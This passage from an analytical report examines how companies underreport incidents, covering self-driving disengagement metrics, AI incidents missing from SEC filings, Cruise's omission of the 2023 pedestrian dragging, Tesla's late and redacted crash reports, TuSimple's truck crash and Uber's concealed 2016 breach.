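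A company that trusts its drivers' judgment reports 60 disengagements, or one every 167 miles, while one that trusts its simulations reports 30, or one every 333 miles. If ten of those 30 happened near schools, and the second company then tells its drivers always to take over there, its next report falls to 20, or one every 500 miles. Its cars seem to go 50% further between disengagements, although the cars have not changed.

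A company could also improve its rate by testing on easier roads. Or it could encourage drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would lower the count but make the tests more dangerous.

A second list of incidents would hardly help here because, if the driver takes over in time, there is no damage, no injury and usually no witness outside the company. The company controls the car's logs, the driver's account and any simulation of what might have happened. An auditor with records of every takeover could apply one definition to all companies, but a researcher with only the published totals can't work out what each company left out.

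### AI incidents in securities filings

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) used the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from the media, to identify 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 that involved 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of them.

They then searched what each company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over the next 12 months, including its annual and quarterly reports and its announcements of major events. The filings specifically identified only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%. For three more, they mentioned a related lawsuit or other legal consequence without properly describing the incident. (When Chincholikar and Chawla reviewed these three, they moved one into the first group.)

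In 278 cases, the filings contained only general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, and just 84 of those warnings matched both. In the remaining 22, the filings contained nothing relevant. The search seems thorough. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 randomly chosen incidents and found no disclosure they had missed, and extending the search to 24 months did not change the total.

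*Whose Risks Count?* reached a similar figure with a larger sample, finding that companies had themselves reported 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. When a company had already warned investors about the type of risk involved in an incident, its next filing repeated the warning word for word in 45% of cases. In another 44%, the changes added nothing about that risk.

Most of these omissions may be lawful. US securities law requires companies to disclose material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Whether an event with an uncertain outcome is material depends on how likely a loss is and how large it would be. An incident that seriously harms one person may not noticeably affect the value of a company as large as Alphabet. The United States has a specific rule for disclosing material cybersecurity incidents to investors, but it had no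 equivalent for AI incidents during the study period.

Most of the incidents that companies disclosed in filings had cost them money or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. Severity may affect disclosure less than cost does. Companies disclosed two of the 42 most severe incidents and four of the 215 least severe, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive.

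The argument that silence is lawful has an exception, because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after the harm has happened. Whether an unchanged warning is misleading depends on its wording and on how much the incident mattered to the business. Neither study tried to determine this case by case.

The results show that an investor who reads only SEC filings will miss most of the incidents the press has reported. They don't show that companies hid these incidents from the public, since nearly all of them had already been in the news. Both lists omit incidents that never became public and incidents at privately owned companies. *Whose Risks Count?* linked OpenAI, which it classed as private, to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

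The near-absence of incident disclosures in the filings may still be evidence about whether managers expect sector-wide loss. A manager who believed that an incident had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the company's main business would find it hard to call that incident immaterial, so perhaps most managers don't expect such consequences. But much of the sample comes from very large companies with several businesses, whose investors might not worry much even if one AI product were ruined.

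### Looking for motive in the gaps

The kinds of incidents that go unreported can be better evidence of motive than the number of them. Suppose a robotaxi company failed to report 10% of the crashes in which another driver hit its car and 40% of those in which its own car was at fault. A careless clerk or a broken data link should lose reports of both kinds at about the same rate, so the difference would suggest that someone was choosing what to leave out.

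Even this would not prove concealment. If the crashes that were the robotaxi's fault mostly involved poles and curbs, nobody would have complained, and the company might not have known about them. To rule that out, an investigator would need to know what data the car sent, who at the company saw it and what they decided to do. That evidence usually comes from internal messages and interviews, which researchers rarely see without an investigation or a lawsuit.

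List-matching also fails to detect omissions within a report. Cruise's report of its October 2023 collision would count as a match in any comparison with police files or news stories, even though it left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

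## How Cruise left the dragging out of its report

Cruise's internal messages can show what the company knew when it wrote its report on the crash of October 2, 2023, which comparing lists can't. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise dealt with regulators after the crash. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report by filing it with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Federal prosecutors later described the same events in less detail but took a harsher view of Cruise's intent.

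### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman was crossing an intersection in downtown San Francisco against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise robotaxi with no passengers. The robotaxi hit her at almost 19 miles per hour, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a reasonable human driver in the robotaxi's place probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either.

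After the collision, the robotaxi braked to a stop in less than two seconds, stood still for under a tenth of a second, and then drove on with the woman underneath. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car was designed to pull over after a side impact instead of staying put. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong. The car dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 miles per hour before a mismatch in its wheel speeds triggered a final stop. Exponent thought an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

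The first part of the crash therefore cleared Cruise of most of the blame, but the second part did not.

### What staff knew, and when

Cruise's support staff reached the scene within 15 minutes. One contractor, who took more than 100 photos and videos, saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped and had some idea that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Remote operators in Arizona may have known too. According to notes from Cruise's interviews the following week, one had seen and heard "bumps" and another had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not determine exactly what the remote team saw (Fortune, 2024).

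That night Cruise called up to 200 employees into an online "war room", where the main concern soon became the news coverage. The fire department had announced that rescuers found a woman pinned under a self-driving car, but had not mentioned the Nissan. Cruise already had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan had hit her first, but it ended before the robotaxi moved again. Staff made a slowed-down version and began playing it to reporters over video calls. Shortly after midnight, the communications team wrote in a draft statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her. Quinn Emanuel found that the team did not yet know this was false.

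At 1:06 a.m., the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, sent colleagues a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. The head of government affairs wanted regulators to see this clip first, but two of his colleagues argued for showing more. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone played the clip to a regulator.

At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity, an engineer, posted in the war room's 77-member chat channel that, based on the car's data, it might have moved one or two car lengths with the woman beneath it. A complete 45-second video from nine cameras had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but no notification went out until 6:28. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6:00 crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

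The senior leaders decided not to correct what Cruise had told the press. One participant told Quinn Emanuel that they expected to lose credibility if they edited a statement they had already agreed on. Well into the afternoon, staff were still playing the shortened video and telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published the false version.

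### The video call and the written reports

Six employees met that morning to prepare for a video call with NHTSA. According to one participant's notes, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". The group decided to play the full video so that nobody could accuse them of hiding anything. They prepared an answer in case officials asked why the car had moved, but nobody planned to bring up the movement first. Employees later described this approach as letting the video speak for itself.

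On the call, which began at 10:30 a.m., the engineer played the video from his home computer, but his connection kept failing, so the picture froze or went blank. At least once he paused the video at the moment of impact to take questions and did not restart it. None of the six Cruise employees told the officials what they had missed. The engineer also said, or agreed with an official who said, that a car should never drive while someone is trapped beneath it. Quinn Emanuel thinks he was probably talking about the rescue, but colleagues later worried that NHTSA believed the car never moved.

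After the call, one of Cruise's lawyers told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received the rest. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m.

At 2:37 p.m., Cruise filed the written report that NHTSA then required within one day. The report left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it told Quinn Emanuel that he hadn't known about the dragging, but he had sent the draft for approval to three people, including the deputy general counsel and the lawyer who had noticed the gap in the video. One revision changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed whether to mention the dragging.

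The follow-up report, due ten days after the crash, was a chance to correct this. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, in particular on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, meaning only her condition. The paralegal then filed the same narrative again and stated that nothing had changed. Cruise's procedures let him do this without any review. (Quinn Emanuel dates this report to October 10 and NHTSA to October 11.)

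Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on November 3, after General Motors pressed it to. One of Cruise's lawyers still thought this was unnecessary because a forthcoming recall notice would cover the dragging.

| Audience | What Cruise first told them | When they got the full account or video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | October 3: call and written report, neither mentioning the dragging | Video on October 3; written account on November 3 |
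| California DMV | October 3: meeting with a video, no mention of the dragging | Video on October 13 |
| CPUC | October 3: phone call, no mention of the dragging | Video on October 19 |
| San Francisco mayor's office | October 3: full video with connection problems, no mention of the dragging | Unclear |
| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | October 3: full video; staff confirmed the second movement when asked | October 3 |
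| Reporters | October 2 and 3: shortened video and a false statement that the car stopped at once | Blog post on October 24 |

Cruise and two of the regulators disagree about what Cruise showed or offered to show them on October 3. The DMV's officials said the footage they saw ended at the car's first stop. All but one of the Cruise employees present said they had played the full video, though with glitches, and an examination of the engineer's computer could not determine which account was right. The employee who phoned the CPUC said he had offered to show the video and the commission's analyst had declined, but she swore that he made no such offer. A second analyst swore that Cruise had not volunteered the video in any of their dealings either (Dilgassa, 2023).

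### How the omission came to light

The video played properly for the first time at 3:30 p.m. on October 3, at a meeting with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and had staff replay the video. When the officials asked whether the woman was underneath the car at the time, Cruise's staff said yes.

Two of the four Cruise employees at that meeting had never seen the full video. One said the second movement was very obvious, and the other called it a "jolt of lightning". But Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024) quotes two people familiar with the video who thought the dragging was easy to miss. Both impressions are plausible, since the car paused only for an instant and the dragging appeared in one of nine small pictures on the screen.

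Word then spread through the local government. By October 5, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors had told a Forbes reporter that the car had dragged the woman about 20 feet. The reporter asked Cruise about this, but the company chose not to answer because it feared another round of coverage. Forbes published the allegation the next day.

The DMV also heard about the second movement from another government agency, and on October 10 it asked Cruise for footage. Cruise produced a nine-minute compilation that lacked the camera angles showing the impact most clearly. On October 13, an official noticed that it was not the nine-camera video, and Cruise uploaded the full version that day. Also on October 13, NHTSA told Cruise that it had learned of the dragging only by watching the video. At a meeting on October 16, DMV officials accused Cruise of misleading them.

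On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits for two reasons. The car's behavior suggested that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely to a collision with a pedestrian. Cruise had also failed to disclose the pull-over, which kept the DMV from judging that risk in time.

### Penalties and losses

Cruise settled with three authorities over what it had failed to tell them.

| Authority | Date | Payment | Other terms |
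|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Additional collision reports |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Corrective plan; regular reports on operations for at least two years |
| US Attorney's Office | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine | Three-year agreement; compliance program; annual reports |

The CPUC's penalty was $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information (Kachwala and Shepardson, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a judge asked why it should not pay more. The order that opened the case, the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), also accused Cruise of misleading the public. Cruise had claimed in its October 24 blog post that it "proactively shared" information with the commission, including the full video.

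NHTSA's *Consent Order* does not explain how the agency arrived at $1.5 million. As a rough comparison, two deficient reports left uncorrected until November 3 would cost a company about $1.5 million at today's maximum daily fine. But the settlement also covered Cruise's other crash reports up to that date. When Cruise reviewed them, it found four more that needed more detail about the crash and its driving system's role.

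In the criminal case, Cruise signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company meets the terms. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation.

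The three payments add up to about $2.1 million, less than half of 1% of the $478 million effect that General Motors reported to investors for Cruise. General Motors also settled with the injured woman for at least $8 million, according to Claims Journal. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software that had made one of them pull over. Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce.

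General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash and its aftermath probably contributed, because they had halted Cruise's commercial driverless service for a year, but the business was also expensive.

It is hard to tell how much of this Cruise would have avoided by describing the dragging on October 3. The recall addressed the car's software, and an honest report would not have removed the DMV's first ground for suspension. But the omission mattered to the DMV. The day before the suspension, a political consultant passed on word from the governor's office that the DMV was angry because it believed Cruise had not shown it the full video. The case therefore can't supply the earlier model's ratio between the harm from an honest report and the harm from a discovered cover-up.

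### Why Cruise left it out

There is little evidence that anyone at Cruise kept quiet to protect the industry. Quinn Emanuel quotes two remarks that suggest this motive. In talking points for an October 13 meeting with NHTSA, Cruise complained that formal investigations damage reputations, "particularly in a nascent industry". On October 24, Vogt asked the DMV's director whether suspending the permit was what the agency wanted to do "for the industry". Both remarks came after Cruise had filed its first two reports, and both were meant to talk a regulator out of acting against Cruise.

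On the night of the crash, executives wrote about threats to Cruise itself. One said the company was "under siege", and another expected attacks from the media and "enemies". Cruise's expansion was at stake. In August, the CPUC (2023) had given the company wider permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and the DMV's director was due at its offices on October 3 to discuss expanding the fleet. According to second-hand accounts, someone who attended the DMV briefing later said Cruise had "dodged a bullet" because officials had not noticed the dragging. Driverless cars were Cruise's whole business, so its executives may not have distinguished between a threat to the company and one to the industry. Still, if they had feared a general shutdown, one might expect someone to have mentioned it that night.

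Concern with press coverage is the best-documented motive. Senior leaders knew their public account was wrong and chose not to correct it. No reporting rule covers what a company tells journalists, so this was not underreporting, but it probably affected what Cruise told regulators. Staff who had spent the night arguing that the Nissan was to blame later gave officials the same account.

Poor communication explains some of the silence. The chief legal officer said he did not know about the dragging when he went into the DMV meeting, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some employees learned of it while watching the video with officials. Poor communication also explains the paralegal's draft, but not why the two lawyers who knew about the second movement did not add it.

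Some employees instead said they thought the narrative only had to describe the collision itself. That reading is hard to defend, because NHTSA's form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". However, the four older reports that Cruise had to amend all concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. This suggests that Cruise habitually wrote too little about what its cars had done, which panic on one night would not explain.

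Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It argued mainly that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials, so hiding the same facts from the DMV would have made little sense. But the firm worked for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators.

In *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024), the city's transport agency disputed the accuracy of Quinn Emanuel's report and objected to the use of Cruise's meeting with city officials as proof of good faith. Details in the report support that objection. Senior Cruise staff had worried about showing the agency any video because they considered the agency an adversary, and the colleagues who argued for showing the video had not yet seen the dragging. At the meeting, Cruise confirmed the car's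 second movement only when officials asked.

Ten months after Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise admitted intent in its agreement with prosecutors. The admission is stronger evidence than a finding by the company's own lawyers, though companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, and prosecutors did not say in their announcement whose intent it was. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Cruise said when it announced the report that the finding of no intent applied to its oral briefings, while the criminal charge was about the written record.

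The record fits something less organized than a calculated cover-up. Hiding the dragging in the written report would have been irrational, because NHTSA had received the video an hour earlier.

Employees who knew about the dragging prepared an answer and waited to be asked. When no one asked, none of them volunteered the information. Each could assume that the video had already shown the dragging or that a colleague had disclosed it.

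### Which rules worked

Cruise left out the dragging even though it was required to describe what happened after the crash. That requirement made the omission a clear violation, and NHTSA and the prosecutors both relied on its wording. If the form had asked only for a description of the crash, Cruise's lawyers could have argued that the company had to report only the collision.

Cruise treated the ten-day report as a formality, so it did not correct the first report. The second report helped the government's case because Cruise had now left out the dragging twice, the second time a week after more than 100 employees had heard about it. NHTSA no longer requires this second report. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or a safety officer approve every report, which would make it harder for a company to blame a paralegal who had not been told what happened.

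A gap in California's rules left both state regulators without a written account of the collision. The DMV's collision form, which asks for a narrative, applied to cars running under a testing permit. Cruise's car was running under a deployment permit, so the company concluded that it did not have to file the form. The CPUC required companies to send it whatever reports the DMV required, so it did not receive one either. Both agencies had to rely on a meeting or a phone call, and they later disagreed with Cruise about what its staff had said and shown.

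Having several regulators partly made up for this. Cruise gave different audiences different amounts of information on the same day, and officials discovered the omission once they talked to each other. City officials, who had no power over Cruise's permits, were the first to ask the right question.

The video was the best evidence, but only for people who had a complete copy and time to replay it. On a live call, Cruise controlled the connection, the camera angles and the pause button. San Francisco's transport agency asked the CPUC to set standards for handing over complete video and audio, which would address this problem. A written account would still be necessary, because viewers can miss things in a video that they would learn from a written description.

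The CPUC's rule against misleading the commission covers omissions of essential facts, whether or not the company meant to mislead, so the CPUC did not have to determine Cruise's motive. Such a rule is easier to enforce than a criminal law that requires proof of intent, although here it led to a much smaller fine.

Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and making witnesses available. Without that cooperation, outsiders would know far less about what Cruise's employees knew that night. But Cruise earned the credit after the government had begun to investigate, and NHTSA's order included no comparable credit for a company that corrected its own report within a few days.

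## Late and withheld reports at Tesla, TuSimple and Uber

Cruise reported its crash on time but left out the worst part. Tesla reported many crashes months after they happened. TuSimple, which developed self-driving trucks, told regulators about a crash that few other people heard about for months. Uber hid a data breach from an agency that was already investigating the company.

### Tesla's late crash reports

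In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crashes that Tesla had reported "several months or more" after they happened. Most were serious enough that Tesla had to report them within one or five days of learning about them. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and the rest over time. The agency found the delays by reviewing the reports.

Tesla told NHTSA that a data collection problem had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla did not immediately answer a request for comment.

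In September, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 123 reports that it suspected were late. Its letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash. For some crashes, Tesla had listed "Internal Data Process Review" as the source of its information. NHTSA asked how employees had discovered these crashes and when the first employee was notified.

The answers matter because the reporting deadline runs from notice, and a car may send crash data to a server months before any employee looks at it. Tesla was late if notice begins when the data arrives, but might have been on time if it begins when an employee reads the data. Under the second interpretation, a company could extend its own deadline by leaving data unread. NHTSA's definition of notice covers information from any source, which favors counting from the data's arrival.

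NHTSA also suspected that Tesla had never reported some crashes. The September letter asked for a list of every reportable crash that Tesla had learned of from customers but not reported. NHTSA dropped this request from a revised letter in October and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data does not confirm. The new question was easier to answer because Tesla no longer had to list its own possible violations. But the revised letter also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had learned about from a newspaper article.

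NHTSA extended the deadline for Tesla's answers from November 6 to November 21, and then to January 16, 2026, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Electrek still described Tesla as under investigation in July 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty since.

At today's maximum daily fine, penalties for 123 late reports would reach the $139 million cap in 41 days. If NHTSA treated the reports as one related series, Tesla would owe no more for filing them six months late than six weeks late.

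One late report may have delayed a safety improvement. On November 27, 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving killed a pedestrian on an Arizona highway (CTV News, *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*). Tesla reported the crash on June 27, 2024, and the next day began updating the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives these dates and adds that, by Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes under review.

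If Tesla learned of the death only in June, its slow detection may have delayed the update by seven months, but if it learned much earlier, it broke the reporting rule. The crash is not among the 123 on the September list, so that list may not include every long delay. NHTSA also found that limitations in how Tesla stored and labeled its data could have led it to underreport such crashes. That would not be concealment unless someone at Tesla knew about the limitations and didn't fix them.

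Some crashes may never appear in Tesla's data. According to the June 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automatic system receives nothing when a crash destroys the car's communications equipment. If so, a company that relies on this system could miss some of its worst crashes, although police and reporters are more likely to hear about those.

### The crash data in the Benavides trial

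A lawsuit over an older crash depended on a similar question about what Tesla knew. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's earlier driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for his phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file with video and other crash data and deleted its own copy. Police and the victims' lawyers later asked for the data, but Tesla did not produce the file and said it did not have it. About five years after the crash, experts working for the victims recovered data from the car's computer showing that Tesla had received the file. Tesla then found it on its own servers. The Washington Post reported this in August 2025, after the trial. Tesla's lawyers said the company had made an honest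 mistake and had not tried to hide anything.

That month, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict was about the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so the $243 million is not a penalty for withholding evidence. But the victims' lawyers had told the jury about the missing data, and the dispute can't have helped Tesla.

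The crash happened two years before NHTSA's order, so this was not underreporting as defined here. But the case shows how little an outsider can do when a company says a file does not exist. The victims needed the car's computer, a court case and specialists who could recover deleted data.

### What Tesla removes from published reports

Tesla also keeps most of what it reports to NHTSA from the public. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla accounts for about 85% of all reports on Level 2 crashes, nearly 4,000 in total, and has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Tesla's choice to redact has therefore removed most Level 2 narratives from the public record. The federal records were still redacted in November 2026, according to *Tesla Autopilot or FSD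 engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

Tesla stopped redacting the narratives in its robotaxi crash reports in May 2026. Until then, it had been the only robotaxi company to withhold all of them, so readers could learn that a Tesla robotaxi had crashed but not how, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in February. Electrek reported that Tesla then refiled its older reports with all 17 narratives visible. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarizes a September 2026 report that also has a readable narrative, about a car that hit a pothole in Dallas.

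The newly visible narratives mostly helped Tesla. That February, EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) had compared the number of crashes with Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers, without information on who had caused them. The narratives showed that inattentive human drivers had run into or sideswiped the robotaxi in most of the crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Milgrom's skeptical buyer, who treats anything withheld as very bad news, would have judged Tesla too harshly.

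But the narratives also revealed that in two of the crashes, a Tesla employee had been driving the car remotely, once into a metal fence and once into a construction barricade. Both cars had a safety monitor and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A third remote operator hit a tree stump in Houston in May.

Readers can also use a narrative to check the rest of a report. In one filing from June 2026, Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop" before another vehicle reversed into it, but elsewhere on the form recorded the car's movement as "Backing".

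Tesla had argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the data became public. It made a more detailed case in March 2026, when it asked NHTSA to keep further data on eight crashes confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) says the files would reveal what its software can do, how its cars transmit data and how the company investigates incidents. That is a plausible reason to protect detailed logs, but a less convincing one for withholding a short description of a crash on a public road. Other carmakers publish such descriptions, and Tesla now does so for its robotaxis. Tesla may be more worried about lawsuits over its Level 2 systems, but it has not given that as its reason.

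### TuSimple's truck crash

On April 6, 2022, a self-driving TuSimple truck on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona, suddenly turned left at about 65 miles per hour, crossed a lane and hit a concrete barrier. TuSimple had people on board to supervise the truck and said nobody was hurt.

TuSimple reported the crash to regulators. By late May, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which oversees trucking companies, had opened a safety investigation. NHTSA's first public release of crash data, in June, included the crash, but only as one entry among many.

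Most people who heard about the crash learned of it in August, when the Wall Street Journal described both the crash and an internal TuSimple report on its cause. Someone had also posted a video online. According to the report, a person in the cab had switched on the driving system without restarting it properly, and the truck then followed a steering command that was two and a half minutes old.

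TuSimple blamed human error. It said it had grounded its fleet after the crash and added an automatic check to prevent the same mistake. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that the software was at fault, because it should never have executed such an old command or allowed a sharp turn at highway speed.

No regulator is known to have penalized TuSimple for how it reported the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $189 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders, who accused it of misleading them about safety, among other things. It did not admit wrongdoing.

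TuSimple had to tell regulators about the crash, and they learned of it early enough to investigate. It had no general duty to explain the cause to the public, so the delay in public knowledge does not make this concealment. TuSimple would have concealed the crash only if it had kept a required fact from regulators. The public record does not establish that it did, though it is unclear how much the company disclosed about the cause in its first report.

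Confidential reporting can still do harm. If another developer had known what went wrong at TuSimple, it could have checked its own trucks in April for old commands. Local drivers and TuSimple's investors had no way to judge the risk. A regulator could have warned other developers about the fault without naming TuSimple.

### Uber's hidden data breach

In 2016, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Uber's data security following a 2014 breach. Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, testified to the agency under oath on November 4. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had stolen more data and wanted money. They had taken information on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's license numbers.

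Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty program, which rewarded researchers for reporting security flaws and normally paid no more than $10,000. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. In effect, Uber relabeled an extortion payment as routine security work, which it did not have to report.

Uber did not disclose the second breach to the FTC or to the drivers whose license numbers had been stolen. Sullivan told a subordinate that the news could not get out. The following summer, Uber negotiated a settlement with the FTC over the first breach, and the FTC staff involved did not know about the second.

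Dara Khosrowshahi took over as Uber's chief executive in 2017 and asked Sullivan about the incident. According to prosecutors, Sullivan removed from a written summary the fact that the hackers had taken data. Uber's own investigation uncovered what had happened, and the company announced the breach in November 2017, a year after the hackers' email. Khosrowshahi said he would make no excuses for it.

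Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia over the breach. The FTC tightened its own settlement with Uber so that the company could face civil penalties if it failed to report certain future breaches. In 2022, Uber admitted that its staff had failed to tell the FTC about the breach. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the company, partly because its new managers had investigated and disclosed the breach.

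In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. The judge instead sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine, but warned that the next person convicted of something similar should expect to go to prison.

Sullivan's lawyers argued that he had protected Uber's users by finding the hackers and having them delete the data. They also pointed out that Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, and a company lawyer had known about the payment. On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreements with the hackers had authorized their access, so he had no felony to conceal. The appeals court rejected this argument and upheld the conviction in March 2025, since a company can't authorize a break-in after it has happened.

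### Does personal liability draw out reports?

The threat of prosecution did not make Sullivan report the breach, although he had once prosecuted computer crime for the federal government. It did help the government reconstruct the cover-up later. The lawyer on his team who knew about the payment testified against him, but only after prosecutors granted the lawyer immunity. One case can't show how many other security chiefs have disclosed breaches because they feared prosecution, and Sullivan's conviction may have influenced some of them since.

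The charges would also be difficult to use against someone who hides an ordinary accident. The obstruction charge was available because the FTC was already investigating Uber. Misprision requires that the defendant know of a felony and actively conceal it. When a robotaxi hits a pole because of a software fault, there may be neither an open investigation nor a felony. A manager who keeps quiet about the crash might break NHTSA's order without committing either of Sullivan's crimes.

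Both crimes also depend on what the person knew, so managers have a reason to avoid finding out, much as Arlen described for companies. Suppose reporting an incident would harm a manager's career by 20, in invented units, and she has a 30% chance of being caught if she hides it. If the personal penalty is 50, her expected penalty for hiding the incident is 15, which is less than 20, so she hides it. Raising the penalty to 100 increases the expected penalty to 30, so she reports it.

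The higher penalty works once she knows about the incident. But she now loses 20 instead of 15 if she finds out, and nothing if she never does, so she has more reason than before to leave the logs unread or to tell her staff not to send her bad news.

Raising the penalty above 100 would not increase this temptation if she trusts that an honest report will protect her, because she can always report and lose only 20. But if she fears prosecution for an honest mistake, a higher penalty makes knowing more dangerous. To reduce the temptation, a regulator can reduce what managers lose by reporting or make them responsible for incidents they should have looked for. Personal liability therefore seems most useful where managers can't easily avoid knowing, as Sullivan couldn't because the hackers wrote to him.

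### What failed concealments can teach

The table compares how long each delay lasted and how it ended. It includes TuSimple, although the evidence does not show that the company concealed anything.

| Case | Delay | How outsiders learned | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's late reports | Several months or more after the crash | NHTSA reviewed Tesla's own filings | None announced |
| Tesla's data in the Benavides case | About five years | Experts recovered data from the car | None specifically for the missing data |
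| TuSimple | Regulators knew within weeks; the public learned the cause after four months | Federal data, a newspaper and an online video | None known for its reporting |
| Uber | One year | New managers investigated and disclosed the breach | $148 million; probation and a $50,000 fine for Sullivan |

NHTSA caught Tesla's delays because Tesla eventually filed the reports. A company that found similar old crashes and never reported them would not have been caught this way. Such an inquiry may therefore discourage companies from filing overdue reports, especially since the order offers no reduced penalty for doing so. NHTSA partly addressed this problem by asking Tesla whether it still had unreviewed data, but it relies on Tesla for the answer.

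The disclosure of Uber's breach depended on luck. If Kalanick had stayed, or if Khosrowshahi had accepted Sullivan's summary, the breach might have stayed secret longer. No regulator had detected it, even with an investigation open.

Enforcement cases can't show how common concealment is. Three known cover-ups would imply a total of about four if three-quarters are discovered, but about 300 if only 1% are. The known cases also make concealment look short-lived. Uber kept its secret for a year, but any company that has kept one for ten years is missing from the sample.

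The sample can also mislead about which incidents companies hide. If companies hid 100 street crashes and 100 incidents on their own servers, and outsiders discovered 20 of the crashes and two of the server incidents, a regulator who judged by the discovered cases would concentrate on street crashes.

### Whether anyone was protecting the industry

None of the three cases contains direct evidence that anyone withheld information to protect a whole industry. Tesla said confidentiality would prevent harm to Tesla, including from what competitors might learn from its files. That concern about competitors is close to the opposite of a shared interest in silence, and Tesla's robotaxi rivals were publishing their own narratives at the time. TuSimple's public defense was about its own truck and the person who had started its software.

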